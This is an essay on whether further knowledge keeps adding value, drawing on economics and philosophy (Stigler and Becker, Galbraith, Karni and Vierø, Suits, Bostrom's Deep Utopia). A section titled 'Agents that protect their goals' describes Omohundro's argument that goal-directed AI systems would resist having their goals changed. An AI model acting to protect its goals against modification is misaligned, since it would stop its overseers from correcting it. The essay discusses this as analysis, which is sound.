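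A very valuable new kind of good could still arrive late. People try hardest to develop what they want most, which is some reason to expect later kinds to be less valuable. But they can only invent what they know how to make, and people brewed beer thousands of years before anyone could make antibiotics. So the order in which goods appeared is a poor guide to their value.

Trammell and Jones try to measure how much better life has become without listing the goods responsible. They use the *value of a statistical life*, which economists infer from the extra pay people require for dangerous jobs. If workers want $1,000 more a year to accept one extra death per 10,000 workers, the value is $10 million. This value equals the utility people expect from the rest of their lives, divided by the utility of an extra dollar. Trammell and Jones show that lifetime utility therefore grows at the growth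 rate of the value of a statistical life, plus the rate at which people discount the future, minus the interest rate.

For the United States from 1940 to 2024, these numbers are 6.0%, 1% and 4.7%, so lifetime utility grew by 2.3% a year, or about sevenfold. A second method, which assumes that the value of a life rises in line with income, gives about a fivefold increase. A conventional calculation, which treats growth as more consumption of the same goods, gives about a doubling. Trammell and Jones interpret the gap as a sign that new and better goods have raised the ceiling.

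But in the first calculation, lifetime utility rose almost ninefold by 1980 and then fell by 0.5% a year. Taken literally, this would mean that Americans' lives got worse during the decades when personal computers, the internet and mobile phones arrived. That is hard to believe, and the result may partly reflect a change in data sources, since the figures up to 1980 come from census records and the 2024 figure comes from a government department.

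The method is also very sensitive to the interest rate. Trammell and Jones use a rate one percentage point above that on short-term government debt, but with a rate four points above it, they find that lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. They add, in a passage quoted in Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, that people may now pay more to avoid death partly because fewer of them believe in heaven. These estimates are therefore weak evidence that new goods have raised the ceiling, and even weaker evidence on whether recent goods have raised it less than earlier ones did.

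## Does new knowledge create new goals or only new means to old ones?

In Trammell's model, the utility function includes every good that will ever exist, and an invention only makes one more of them available, so people value string quartets before anyone has written one. But perhaps nobody wants string quartets until some exist. The invention would then give people a new goal as well as a new good, and it would be less obvious that they had been missing anything before.

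Whether new knowledge creates new goals matters because the proof that gains from knowledge must shrink applies only to fixed goals. If a civilization kept acquiring new goals, its gains would not have to shrink, even if each goal had a maximum score.

### Stable tastes and changing skills

Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* that tastes hardly change over time or differ between people. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which are the same for everyone and will still be there next year. They argued that when people's behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes.

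The more good music people hear, the more of it they tend to want. Stigler and Becker argue that this apparent counterexample to fixed goals involves no change in taste. In their account, people ultimately want "music appreciation", which they produce themselves out of time and skill. Listening builds skill, so producing the same amount of appreciation later takes less time.

Suppose an hour of listening gives a beginner one unit of appreciation and an expert ten, so that a unit takes the expert six minutes instead of sixty. If the elasticity of demand for appreciation with respect to the time needed per unit is 2, the expert wants a hundred times as much appreciation as the beginner and spends ten times as many hours listening. If it is 0.5, the expert wants only about three times as much and spends about two-thirds less time listening.

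Each dose of heroin makes later doses less effective, so the price of euphoria rises. If a user comes to need four times as much heroin for the same euphoria, and the price elasticity of their demand for euphoria is 0.5, they take twice as much heroin and get half as much euphoria. In this account, the user's taste for heroin hasn't changed, though an observer might conclude that it had grown.

Stigler and Becker treat advertising and fashion similarly. An advertisement changes what people believe a product will do for them, which makes what they really want seem cheaper. People who follow fashion buy new clothes as a means to social distinction. Distinction is a positional good, so when others dress better, people have to spend more to keep up.

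Stigler and Becker admitted that nobody can directly prove their thesis that tastes are stable, and defended it as the more useful assumption. It may be more useful for predicting what people buy. But an economist who can postulate unobserved skills and commodities can reconcile almost any behaviour with stable tastes. If someone takes up chess, the economist can say they always wanted mental exercise, or distinction, or "chess appreciation".

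If everything people do serves a short list of goals, such as health, pleasure and distinction, and each has a ceiling, then capability has to level off. If every new pastime has to be listed as a separate goal, the list may be endless. So even if tastes never change, it doesn't follow that capability has a ceiling.

### Wants that grow out of activities

Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), thought that wants lead to activities only in the earliest stages of human development, and that afterwards new activities mostly lead to new wants. For example, a small, well-built cabin gives excellent shelter, but people who take up studying or entertaining guests also want quiet and more room. He also describes a fisherman who delights in handling his boat well even when nobody is watching. It is hard to see how the fisherman could have wanted that before he learned to sail.

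The economist Thomas Banfield claimed that satisfying a lower want *creates* a higher one. William Stanley Jevons corrected him, saying that it only *permits* the higher want to show itself, and Marshall agreed with Jevons in a footnote to his chapter. For example, a hungry farmer who takes up painting after a good harvest may have wanted to paint all along.

Marshall didn't think new wants appear automatically. He described people who had more money but no new ambitions, though his examples (Black West Indians after emancipation and English labourers who drank) mostly reflect Victorian prejudice. Elsewhere in *Principles of Economics* he wrote that wants are endlessly various but that each want has a limit. If so, capability stays useful only as long as new wants keep appearing.

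The American economist Frank Knight thought people would always develop new goals. In *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation*, Knight (1922) argued that an ordinary person chiefly wants "more, and better wants". In his view, people strive more for what they think they ought to like than for what they are inclined to like, and each thing they get is partly a means to wanting something further. His evidence was that most people treat bad taste as a fault rather than a mere difference. In a line quoted on Econlib (2013), he called life "an exploration in the field of values".

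A defender of fixed goals could easily reply to Knight that wanting better wants is itself a goal, and one that might never change. A student who learns to like Schubert would be pursuing a lasting goal of having good taste. This seems a fair description of some people, but it doesn't imply that capability levels off relative to that goal. Someone whose taste could always improve by a worthwhile amount would never have enough capability, even with a single fixed goal.

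### Wants created by production

If making things creates the wants they satisfy, there may be little point in making them. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith drew roughly this conclusion in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958). He imagined a man whom demons attack each morning with a passion for silk shirts or orange squash. We should applaud the man's efforts to get these things. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and each purchase stirred them up further, he might be better off with fewer demons.

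Galbraith thought that rich societies create new wants in two ways. People want what they see their neighbours enjoying, and companies advertise. In a later edition he put total advertising expenditure at about $110 billion in 1987. He argued that wants that depend on advertising can't be very urgent, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. He concluded that we can no longer assume people are better off at a higher level of production than at a lower one.

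Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961, in an essay reprinted in *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025). He agreed that people learn most of their wants from others, and thought the only innate ones were probably for food, shelter and sex. But he argued that nobody wanted literature before it existed, and that it would be absurd to conclude from this that literature is worth little. He also denied that companies *determine* what people want, because each company's rivals are also trying to do so and customers can still choose among them.

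Hayek added that foolish spending doesn't show that people have run out of important needs. He remembered Europeans who went short of food to dress respectably.

Hayek seems clearly right that a learned want can matter. But Galbraith's argument is still partly right, because some wants make people worse off until they satisfy them. The table gives a made-up example of each possibility, with welfare in points.

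| | Before anyone knows of it | Wanting it but not having it | Having it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novels | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| A status symbol | 50 | 40 | 50 |

Someone who knows about either good gains ten points by getting it, so people might pay the same for both. But the novels leave them better off than before anyone had thought of novels, while the status symbol only undoes the harm of wanting it. A civilization that kept inventing status symbols could make ten-point gains forever and never get above 50, as in the cycle of new weapons and new defences. Many products probably belong partly in both rows.

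### Values people can't yet appreciate

People sometimes set out to acquire a new value. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard considers a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. The student can't fully explain what is good about the music, since that is what she hopes to learn. Callard calls the student's reason *proleptic*, meaning that it stands in for a better reason that she expects to understand later.

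Stigler and Becker would say that the student is investing in a skill to produce something she already values. We could test this by offering her a pill that would make her favourite pop songs exactly as enjoyable as Schubert would be after years of study. If she only wanted enjoyment, she should take the pill and drop the class. Callard's student would presumably refuse, because she thinks she is failing to hear something in the music. An economist could still answer that she has always valued appreciating classical music in particular, but it is odd to say that she fully had this goal when symphonies put her to sleep.

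In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices that are even harder to fit into a fixed utility function. Having a child, for example, can teach people something they could not have learned any other way, and can also change what they care about. Before the birth, they don't know what parenthood will be like for them or what they will want afterward. Paul suggests they can instead ask whether they want to find out who they would become.

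Suppose a couple rate their present life at 60 and life with a child at 40. After having a child, they rate their new life at 90 and their old one at 30. They have lost 20 points by their old goals and gained 60 by their new ones. We can't say they have gone from 60 to 90, because the zero point and the unit of each scale are arbitrary.

V(t), the utility of the best option open to a civilization, has the same problem. If the civilization's goals change completely, we can't say whether it has become more capable of getting what it wants unless something connects the old utility scale to the new one.

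### Outcomes nobody had thought of

Economists have found such a connection for a milder kind of change called *awareness growth*, in which people become aware of a possibility they had never conceived. In ordinary learning, they rule out possibilities. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) gives the example of Columbus, who could weigh up reaching India, turning back or sinking, but not discovering a new continent. It also mentions syphilis, a consequence of sex that Europeans learned of only after his voyage.

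In the model, a person starts with a list of possible acts and a list of possible outcomes. A *state* specifies the outcome of every act, so two acts and two outcomes give four states. Discovering a third outcome adds five states to the original four, making nine. Discovering a third act instead splits each of the original four in two, making eight.

Karni and Vierø assume that a discovery doesn't change how people rank gambles among outcomes they already knew about. From this and some standard assumptions, they prove that the new utility function can keep the old value for every known outcome and add a value for the new one.

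For example, suppose the worst outcome a sailor knows about has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1. He then learns of something better. If he is indifferent between the old best outcome for certain and a gamble with a one in three chance of the new outcome and a two in three chance of the old worst one, the new outcome has a utility of 3. Learning of new dangers extends the scale downwards. If he is indifferent between the old worst outcome for certain and a gamble with a 20% chance of a new disease and an 80% chance of the old best outcome, the disease has a utility of −4.

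The sailor's utility function is bounded at every moment because his list of outcomes is finite. But its maximum has risen from 1 to 3, and further discoveries could keep raising it without changing his mind about anything he already knew. In that case, the gains from knowledge would not have to shrink.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that new outcomes will be better than old ones, or that anyone will be able to bring them about. The sailor may have gained a new goal, or the new outcome may always have had a utility of 3 for him and he has only just discovered that part of his utility function. The mathematics is equally consistent with both.

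### Objections to reverse Bayesianism

Karni and Vierø also derive a rule for beliefs, called *reverse Bayesianism*. When people become aware of a new possibility, they should keep the relative odds of the old ones. Someone who gives two possibilities chances of 75% and 25%, and then becomes aware of a third and gives it 20%, should lower the first two to 60% and 20%.

Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Beyond Uncertainty* that this rule often fails. Suppose you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You think they are probably having an affair rather than just being good friends. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party for you, which hadn't occurred to you. This should make an affair less likely *relative* to friendship, so the old odds shouldn't stay the same. Similarly, first hearing of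 special relativity changed physicists' relative confidence in different hypotheses about the speed of light.

Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may hold within Karni and Vierø's more restricted model. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) proposes handling such counterexamples in two separate stages, in which people first revise their picture of what is possible and then extend their beliefs to cover it. Schipper (2025) would let people abandon their earlier beliefs altogether when they become aware of something new, and suggests this may suit transformative experiences better.

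These objections concern beliefs, and Steele and Stefánsson take people's basic ends as given. But the assumption about gambles seems open to a similar objection. Someone who has preferred instant coffee to tea may discover espresso, find instant coffee undrinkable afterwards, and now choose tea when there is no espresso. The discovery has reversed their ranking of two old outcomes, so they can't just add a number for espresso to their old scale.

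People can't plan for a particular discovery of this sort, but they can expect to make some. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that if you predict you would rank two options differently after becoming more aware, with nothing else about you changing, you should already rank them that way. A civilization that expected its better-informed descendants to care about something it ignores would therefore have a reason to care about it now. This seems sensible but hard to apply, because we rarely know how greater awareness would change our preferences.

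### Goals that depend on old concepts

New science can also undermine the concepts in which people state their goals. In a 2011 paper about artificial agents, Peter de Blanc called this an *ontological crisis*. If an agent defines its goal in terms of one model of the world and then adopts a better model, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning.

De Blanc proposed translating the agent's goals from its old model of the world into its new one. The agent finds the mapping between old and new states that makes the two models agree best about the results of its actions, then uses that mapping to transfer its utilities. Sometimes this should be easy. An agent that wanted its house full of caloric, the fluid chemists once thought heat was made of, could keep lighting the stove. But if it wanted to please the spirit of a river, it might find nothing in the new model that corresponded to its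 goal.

Medicine provides a real example. Doctors trying to keep a patient alive used to have little reason to distinguish a working heart from a working brain, because when either failed the other soon did too. Ventilators then made it possible for a patient's heart to keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. It became unclear whether such patients were still alive, and in 1968 a Harvard committee proposed counting them as dead. De Blanc's kind of translation doesn't help much here, because people can agree completely about what will happen to the patient and still disagree about what they had meant by keeping someone alive.

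A crisis of this kind could leave a civilization with more to do or less. Some goals would split into several, as this one did, while others would disappear before anyone achieved them.

### Endless problems

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that problems are inevitable but soluble. He defines a problem as a conflict between ideas, such as a theory that doesn't fit an observation. Every solution contains errors and leads to further problems, so progress has no final state. But people can solve any particular problem with the right knowledge, unless the laws of physics forbid it.

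Rescher reached a related conclusion about science by developing Kant's remark that every answer raises a new question. Questions rest on assumptions. Nobody could ask for the half-life of plutonium, for example, without knowing about radioactive decay. New answers supply assumptions for new questions, but they also discredit old assumptions. When chemists stopped believing in phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly gave off, they stopped asking how much it weighed. So new questions can keep arising forever without the number of open questions growing.

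Even if problems never run out, only a limited number might be worth solving. After Augustus De Morgan noticed the shortage of sevens in Shanks's digits of pi, he could have asked how often each pair of digits appeared, then each triple, and so on forever. Most people would soon lose interest. Deutsch could reply that a conflict between ideas becomes a problem only when it bothers somebody. Every problem would then be worth solving to some extent, but the total benefit of solving infinitely many of them could still be very small.

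### How much new goals could add

A simple calculation shows what it would take for new goals to keep capability useful. It is an illustration and not a model of any real civilization. Number the new goals in the order in which people acquire them. Let w(n) be the value of meeting goal n in full, and let s(n) be the share of it that is unmet when it arrives. If people eventually meet every goal, the gains to come are

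w(1)s(1) + w(2)s(2) + w(3)s(3) + …

| Value of each new goal | Share unmet on arrival | Total from 10 goals | From 1,000 | From 1,000,000 | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, … | all | 1.998 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, … | all | 2.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | none |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, … | 1, 1/2, 1/3, … | 1.55 | 1.644 | 1.645 | 1.645 |
| always 1 | always a tenth | 1 | 100 | 100,000 | none |

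The first two rows follow the same pattern as the earlier sums for new kinds of goods. In the second row, the total reaches 10 after 12,367 goals and 20 after about 272 million.

The third row has the same goals as the second, but each new goal is closer to being met when it arises than the one before. This could easily happen in an advanced civilization, where people with cheap energy, good medicine and capable machines might already be able to do most of what any new goal required. The total gain then has a limit of pi squared divided by six. In the fourth row, nine-tenths of every new goal is already met, but the gains still add up without limit because the goals never become less important.

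Gains can continue without limit only if new goals keep mattering and existing capability keeps falling short of them. If either the value of new goals or the share of them left unmet shrinks fast enough, the gains run out even as new goals keep appearing.

The calculation leaves out several complications. If people can never meet part of a goal, that part adds nothing. If a new goal is mostly an old one under another name, only the difference should count. People may also lose interest in old goals, as they do with fashions, so each new goal only replaces an old one. And goals that need matter or energy compete for them, so a civilization with finite resources may not be able to meet all of these goals at once.

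### Why the share of goals met can fall

A civilization might judge itself by the share of its goals that it meets, rather than by the sum of what it has achieved. Suppose it has ten equally important goals and meets nine of them in full, for a score of 90%. It then discovers ten more goals of the same importance, each of which is 20% met. That is equivalent to meeting 11 goals out of 20, so its score drops to 55% even though nobody has lost anything.

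After a long period of progress, the civilization meets the equivalent of 16 goals out of 20. That is nearly twice as much as it achieved at the start, but its score has fallen from 90% to 80%. If it kept gaining new goals fast enough, its score could fall forever while it became more capable.

The share of goals met is a poor measure of capability, because a civilization could score 100% by forgetting every goal except one it had already met. But if people judge their own lives roughly by this share, average life satisfaction could fall while discovery was still doing a lot of good.

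Adding up achievements can mislead too. A civilization could raise its total by persuading everyone to want the sun to rise each morning, a new goal that is already fully met. The sum in the table avoids this mistake because it counts only the unmet share, but it would still count an unmet desire that advertisers had just created for a status symbol. We can't learn from counting goals whether meeting a new one makes people better off than they were before they had it, as with novels.

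### Agents that protect their goals

Some agents would try not to acquire new goals. *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, argues that most goal-directed AI systems would try to keep their goals as they are. Omohundro imagined a system that loves books, and an arsonist who alters it so that it enjoys burning them. The change would be a disaster by the system's present goals, so the system has a strong reason to prevent it. Bostrom calls this tendency *goal-content integrity*.

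An agent would not welcome even a harmless-looking new goal. Suppose it wants only paperclips and has enough metal for a million. If it came to care equally about staples, it might make half a million of each. Its future self would be content, but by its present standards it would have lost half a million paperclips.

Discovering new outcomes wouldn't extend this agent's utility scale either, because it can rate any outcome, however surprising, by counting the paperclips. If its goals are bounded as well as protected, the gains from further knowledge have to shrink, no matter how many new problems it finds.

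Omohundro and Bostrom both mention exceptions. An agent might have preferences about its own goals, such as wanting to become more compassionate, or might change its goals so that others would trust it. Knight's ordinary person and Callard's music student are also exceptions, because they want, in part, to value things they don't yet value. So whether new knowledge keeps capability useful depends partly on what sort of agents acquire it.

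Human beings seem to protect their goals much less carefully than Omohundro's agents would. They also die, and their children grow up with activities and inventions that earlier generations never knew. A civilization whose members all resisted new goals could still acquire them as new generations replaced old ones. If people lived for many centuries, or built machines to pursue their present goals forever, this source of new goals would mostly disappear.

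But longer lives might not make people so rigid. Stigler and Becker argue that older people adapt less to a new environment mainly because they have few years left to benefit from new skills. If that is the reason, a 200-year-old who expected to live another 800 years could be as willing as a teenager to take up something new.

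## If every practical need were met, would further discovery be idle?

Suppose a civilization has cured every disease, made itself permanently safe and given its members all the comfort they can enjoy. Further discovery could then be idle because it has no practical use, because it has no value of any kind, or because it interests no one. The first is true by assumption, but it doesn't imply the other two. The later decimals of pi that Shanks calculated had no practical use, but they interested him. Interest and value are also different. Gossip can fascinate people without being worth knowing, and a truth could be worth knowing even if it bored everybody.

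### Stent's golden age

The molecular biologist Gunther Stent predicted in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) that discovery would lose both its usefulness and its interest. According to a review of the book by two Caltech professors, Dickerson and Delbruck, Stent thought progress came from a "will to power", a desire to control the outside world that children acquire when they grow up in insecure conditions. Progress makes life more secure, so each generation passes on less of this desire, until progress stops. Stent saw the hippies as an early sign of the change and compared the society he expected to an idealized Polynesia.

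He also thought the sciences were running out of problems. Research would become less useful once people had overcome hunger, cold and disease. Chemistry and biology would soon have no deep questions left. Physics had no natural end, but it was becoming too expensive, and it was less and less clear what physicists were trying to find out. Gödel's theorem kept mathematics open-ended, but people might not have evolved brains capable of pursuing it. As results became more abstract, they would mean less to people, who would gradually lose interest.

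Dickerson objected that Stent had overlooked the invention of farming, which also freed many people from a full-time struggle to survive. A few early farmers may have idled away their spare time, but others became artisans, and the surplus eventually supported cities and writing. Dickerson imagined a scholar of hunting who complains that people with penned animals will lose the will to hunt and sink into self-indulgence. He also thought natural selection had favoured curiosity, so it wouldn't disappear along with hardship.

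The farming example is weaker than it looks, because early farmers still lacked many things and used their surplus to get them. The point about curiosity is better. Stent's argument also requires almost everyone to lose interest, since a few enthusiasts are enough to keep discovery going. If one person in a million still wanted to do mathematics, a population of ten billion would have ten thousand mathematicians.

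Horgan later took up Stent's idea of a "new Polynesia" in *The End of Science*. According to a review in Reason, many of the scientists he interviewed wanted to find the answers but also to go on asking questions.

### Inquiry as a game

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought this second wish would outlast every practical need. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he imagined a utopia where telepathically controlled machines instantly provide whatever people want, including complete scientific knowledge. *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay* (Yorke, 2019) quotes his observation that a scientist who solves a major problem feels let down and can't wait to start on another. Suits called this the "Alexandrian condition", after Alexander the Great, who despaired when he had no more worlds to conquer. Suits concluded that people in utopia would have nothing left to do but play games. An introduction to the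 book, quoted in *According to the Map, We’ve Only Gone Four Inches*, describes a character who decides not to look up a scientific answer because he can find it by experiment.

Suits defined playing a game as trying to bring about some state of affairs using only the means that the rules allow. The rules must forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones, and players must accept the rules just because they make the activity possible. In short, playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The scientist in utopia wants an answer but refuses to look it up, much as a golfer wants the ball in the hole but refuses to carry it there.

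Is he still discovering anything? He learns something he didn't know, but his civilization doesn't. The table compares his case with three others.

| Inquiry | Is it a game? | Does the civilization learn anything? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone works out an answer after refusing to look it up | Yes | No |
| Someone proves a theorem, unaware that others have already proved it | No | No |
| Someone proves a new theorem without a computer, for the challenge | Yes | Yes |
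| Someone proves a new theorem by the quickest method available | No | Yes |

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had few books, so he rediscovered many results that European mathematicians already knew. He wasn't playing a game, because he hadn't chosen to work without their answers.

The third row is a problem for Suits, who assumed that the machines already had every answer. Mathematics never runs out of open questions, so they could not. People in his utopia could therefore make new discoveries, even if they worked by hand for fun and a machine would have been quicker.

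Erspamer and Ridge (2021), in *Are there really games in Utopia?*, find a different problem. Suits defined efficiency as using as little as possible of a *limited* resource, but nothing is limited in his utopia. No method there can be inefficient, so by his own definition nobody there can play games. They suggest adopting the philosopher Thomas Hurka's amendment, in which players accept the rules because the rules make the activity difficult. The amended definition fits inquiry well, since finding an answer by experiment is harder than looking it up, however plentiful laboratories are.

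Difficulty is also part of what Hurka values in games. In *Games and the Good* (Hurka and Tasioulas), he argues that a game's goal is trivial in itself, so the game's value lies in the process, not the product. John Tasioulas replies that the main good in games is play rather than achievement. Inquiry differs from a game like golf because its product, an answer, might be worth having. According to New Statesman (2019), Hurka thinks curing a disease is good anyway but more admirable if it is hard. But the scientist in utopia could look up the answer at once, so by working it out himself he gains only the achievement or the fun, unless he also comes to understand the answer better.

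Yorke doubts that such games would stay interesting. He argues that people with endless time to study chess would eventually find it boring, especially if everything knowable was already known. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) replies that machines may solve games in ways people can't follow. In draughts, for example, computer scientists proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, but people still enjoy playing because nobody can remember the full solution.

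### Knowledge as a final goal

Many philosophers think knowledge is good in itself. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, uses it as an example of something that could be intrinsically good, and his book *The Best Things in Life* lists it alongside pleasure, achievement, virtue and friendship. If knowledge is a final goal, a civilization that has met all its practical needs still has an unmet goal as long as there is something worth knowing that it doesn't know. Discovery would then be worthwhile for its own sake, as friendship is, even if it had no practical use.

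This is a strong argument that discovery would still have value, but it raises the question of which truths count. Suppose every truth has some value, and a proof of a major theorem is worth as much as a million digits of pi. The 314 trillion digits in the current record would then be worth as much as 314 million major theorems, far more than mathematicians have ever proved. It is hard to believe that one server produced more value in 110 days than mathematicians have in all of history, so further digits must have almost no value, or none.

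The trillionth digit of pi explains nothing else, unlike Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which he completed in 1994. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Wiles proved it by connecting two apparently unrelated areas of mathematics, and others used his methods to prove further results.

Hurka defends a standard like this in his 1993 book *Perfectionism*, holding that knowledge is worth more if it is general and explains many other things. By that standard, some facts about the digits could be very valuable. A proof that all ten digits are equally common in the long run would cover infinitely many digits and would show that De Morgan's shortage of sevens was just chance.

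Being the output of a short program isn't enough to make digits worthless. A short program can also list every theorem that follows from a set of axioms, and would eventually print Fermat's Last Theorem along with an enormous number of trivial results. So the value of Wiles's proof can't come from its being impossible to generate mechanically. It seems more likely to come from the proof's explanatory power.

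If only deep truths are valuable, an endless supply of theorems no longer guarantees an endless supply of valuable knowledge. There could be infinitely many deep truths, or only a few thousand, followed by infinitely many minor ones.

### Could interesting discoveries run out?

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers what people would live for in a "post-instrumental" world, where no practical purpose requires human effort. Such a world involves more than machines taking people's jobs. In a review of the same name, Hammerton (2024) explains that exercise would be unnecessary if tiny robots could condition people's bodies while they slept, and study would be unnecessary if AI could edit knowledge directly into their brains.

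Bostrom, as quoted in steve.blog (2024), predicts that objective interestingness will probably peak around the development of machine superintelligence. It might stay extremely high for about a decade, then fall well below its level during even fairly stagnant periods of history, because people or machines may have found the most important things by then.

The reviewer on steve.blog calls this forecast "patently false", arguing that ideas are combinations of earlier ideas and so have no upper bound. But as with recipes, the number of combinations can grow forever while the best ones hardly improve. The forecast also depends on how many important truths there are, which nobody knows. Bostrom himself suggests that scientists and artists could represent the world's changing patterns rather than its timeless laws, and that those patterns might never run out. He adds that other minds would find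 them far more efficiently than people could. That is a problem for people who want to be needed, but it wouldn't leave anyone without something new to think about.

People could also change their standard of what is interesting. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom suggests that people who had exhausted the existing kinds of art could adjust their criteria slightly and start to notice finer differences. The same would apply to scientific truths.

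If every practical need were met, people could still come to find new discoveries interesting, either by learning to notice more or by changing what interests them. A listener who learns to hear how two performances of a quartet differ has found something that was there all along. But if people rewired their brains so that each new digit of pi thrilled them, they would have found nothing except more digits. With enough rewiring, discovery would always interest someone, and in that sense would never be idle, but people's interest would no longer be evidence that a discovery was worth making.

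In his Overcoming Bias review of the book, Hanson was more interested in what vastly more capable creatures would do than in what someone like Bostrom would do among them. He expects future values to be very different, and points out that Bostrom says little about honour or having many descendants, which have mattered greatly to other cultures. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* similarly objects that Bostrom never considers how non-human minds would fare. This is a fair criticism of any detailed forecast, including one of boredom. If we can't predict what our descendants will value, we can't be confident that they will run out of interesting things to discover.

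Alexander worries that too much understanding could spoil other activities. If scientists could calculate exactly how much anyone could lift after a given training programme, weightlifting contests would lose their suspense. Bostrom briefly mentions zones without utopia's safety measures, where climbing Everest could still be dangerous. Alexander asks whether such zones could also erase people's knowledge, so that they could live with unanswered questions again.

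If so, people could keep rediscovering the same truths forever. Suppose someone forgets a theorem every century and then works it out again. They gain the same amount of knowledge each time, but never know more than they did at the start.

### Boredom in an endless life

A person who lived long enough might tire of discovery even if there was always more to find. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would eventually become unbearable. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, whom an elixir of life has kept at age 42 for 300 years. Everything that could mean much to a person like her has already happened to her, and she has become bored and cold. She finally refuses to take more of the elixir and dies.

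Williams thought people who lived forever would run out of experiences that mattered to them unless their characters changed. But if they changed enough to prevent this, he thought, it would be unclear why their earlier selves should look forward to such a future. He doubted that even someone absorbed in intellectual inquiry would still find it as fulfilling if it were all they could ever do.

The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that Williams had overlooked *repeatable* pleasures. Some pleasures are self-exhausting, such as doing something once to prove that one can. Others, such as good food and music, stay enjoyable if people leave enough time between occasions. Bostrom similarly says, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, that someone drinking their 162,330th cup of tea on their 200th birthday may enjoy it as much as one a century earlier.

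Discovery is partly of each kind. Nobody can discover the same thing twice unless they forget it, but the *activity* of discovery could be repeatable, like eating good meals, as long as there are always new problems that differ enough from one another. Williams's example doesn't show that such problems would run out, because Makropulos is fictional and her interests hardly change. Nobody has lived much past 120, so there is no direct evidence either way. In *Book review*, on *Deep Utopia*, Bayesian Investor expects that someone who lived for millions of years would come to feel very differently about needing a purpose.

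### Do larger minds find more to discover?

In his 2008 essay "Complex Novelty", the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks whether people could avoid running out of worthwhile problems by becoming more intelligent. He discusses a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has altered his own mind to love carving table legs and has made 162,329 of them. (Bostrom's tea drinker is presumably a reference to this character.) Yudkowsky wants problems that teach him something new rather than this kind of satisfaction.

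Greater intelligence has two opposite effects on the supply of such problems. A quick learner uses them up faster, partly because more of them look alike. Noughts and crosses can amuse a young child for weeks, but most adults know how to avoid losing and see every game as much the same. Greater intelligence also brings harder problems within reach, so adults can enjoy chess, which is too hard for a toddler. Yudkowsky thinks the second effect is much larger, since people have more available to them than chimpanzees do, by far more than the difference in brain size would suggest.

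Whether a larger mind runs out of new ideas sooner than a smaller one depends on how fast it works and how many of its ideas it recognizes as minor variations on others. Suppose a small mind can grasp ideas that take ten binary digits to write down, and a large mind can grasp ideas that take twenty. The small mind then has about a thousand ideas to explore, and the large mind has about a million. If the large mind works ten times faster, its ideas still last a hundred times as long. But if it sees only two thousand of them as more than minor variations, while the small mind finds all of its thousand fresh, the large mind runs out in a fifth of the time.

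Yudkowsky's evidence that new insights never run out comes from the *busy beaver* problem. The problem is to find, for each number n, the most steps a simple computing machine with n internal states can take before stopping, excluding machines that never stop. In 2024, an online collaboration proved that the answer for five states is 47,176,870. No single method can find the answer for every n, so mathematicians will always need new ideas to get further.

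This is a good argument that a growing mind would never run out of *difficult* problems. It is weaker evidence that the mind would never run out of worthwhile ones, because the ideas needed for a machine with a thousand states might explain nothing except that machine. Physical limits would also eventually stop minds from growing.

### What people understand for themselves

Even if a civilization stopped making discoveries, its members would still have plenty to learn. Suppose it had found a million deep truths, and each took a person a week to understand. Learning them all would take about 19,000 years, and someone who studied for eighty years would get through about four thousand. Children would be born knowing none of them, so as long as people died and had children, they would never run out of truths to learn.

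Conversely, machines could keep proving deep theorems that no person understood, so the civilization's knowledge would grow without anyone understanding more. Whether this would satisfy the goal of knowledge depends on whether the goal is to possess truths or to understand them. Most of the known digits of pi are stored on disks, and almost nobody has looked at them. A proof left unread in the same way doesn't seem much better.

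Brain editing would let people understand things without studying them. In an interview with Bostrom, Bi recalls Bostrom's view that this might be one of the hardest technologies to develop, because it could mean changing billions or trillions of connections in the brain. If it worked, anyone who only wanted to understand the deep truths could do so all at once, but those who wanted to work things out for themselves would have to refuse the procedure, like the scientist in Suits's utopia.

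### What depends on a theory of well-being

Philosophers disagree about what makes a person's life go well. *Hedonists* think only pleasure and the absence of pain matter. *Desire theorists* think a person's life goes well when they get what they want. *Objective-list theorists* think some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The table applies these theories to four cases, using an objective list that includes pleasure, knowledge and achievement.

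| Case | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Happy people have no curiosity and discover nothing | They miss nothing | They miss nothing | They miss knowledge and achievement |
| Someone enjoys a "discovery" that is secretly false | As good as a real one | Worse, if they wanted the truth | Worse |
| Someone enjoys working out an answer they could look up | Good | Good, if they want to do it | Good, mainly as an achievement |
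| Someone forgets a truth in order to enjoy finding it again | Good | Good, if they want to do it | More achievement, but less knowledge for a while |

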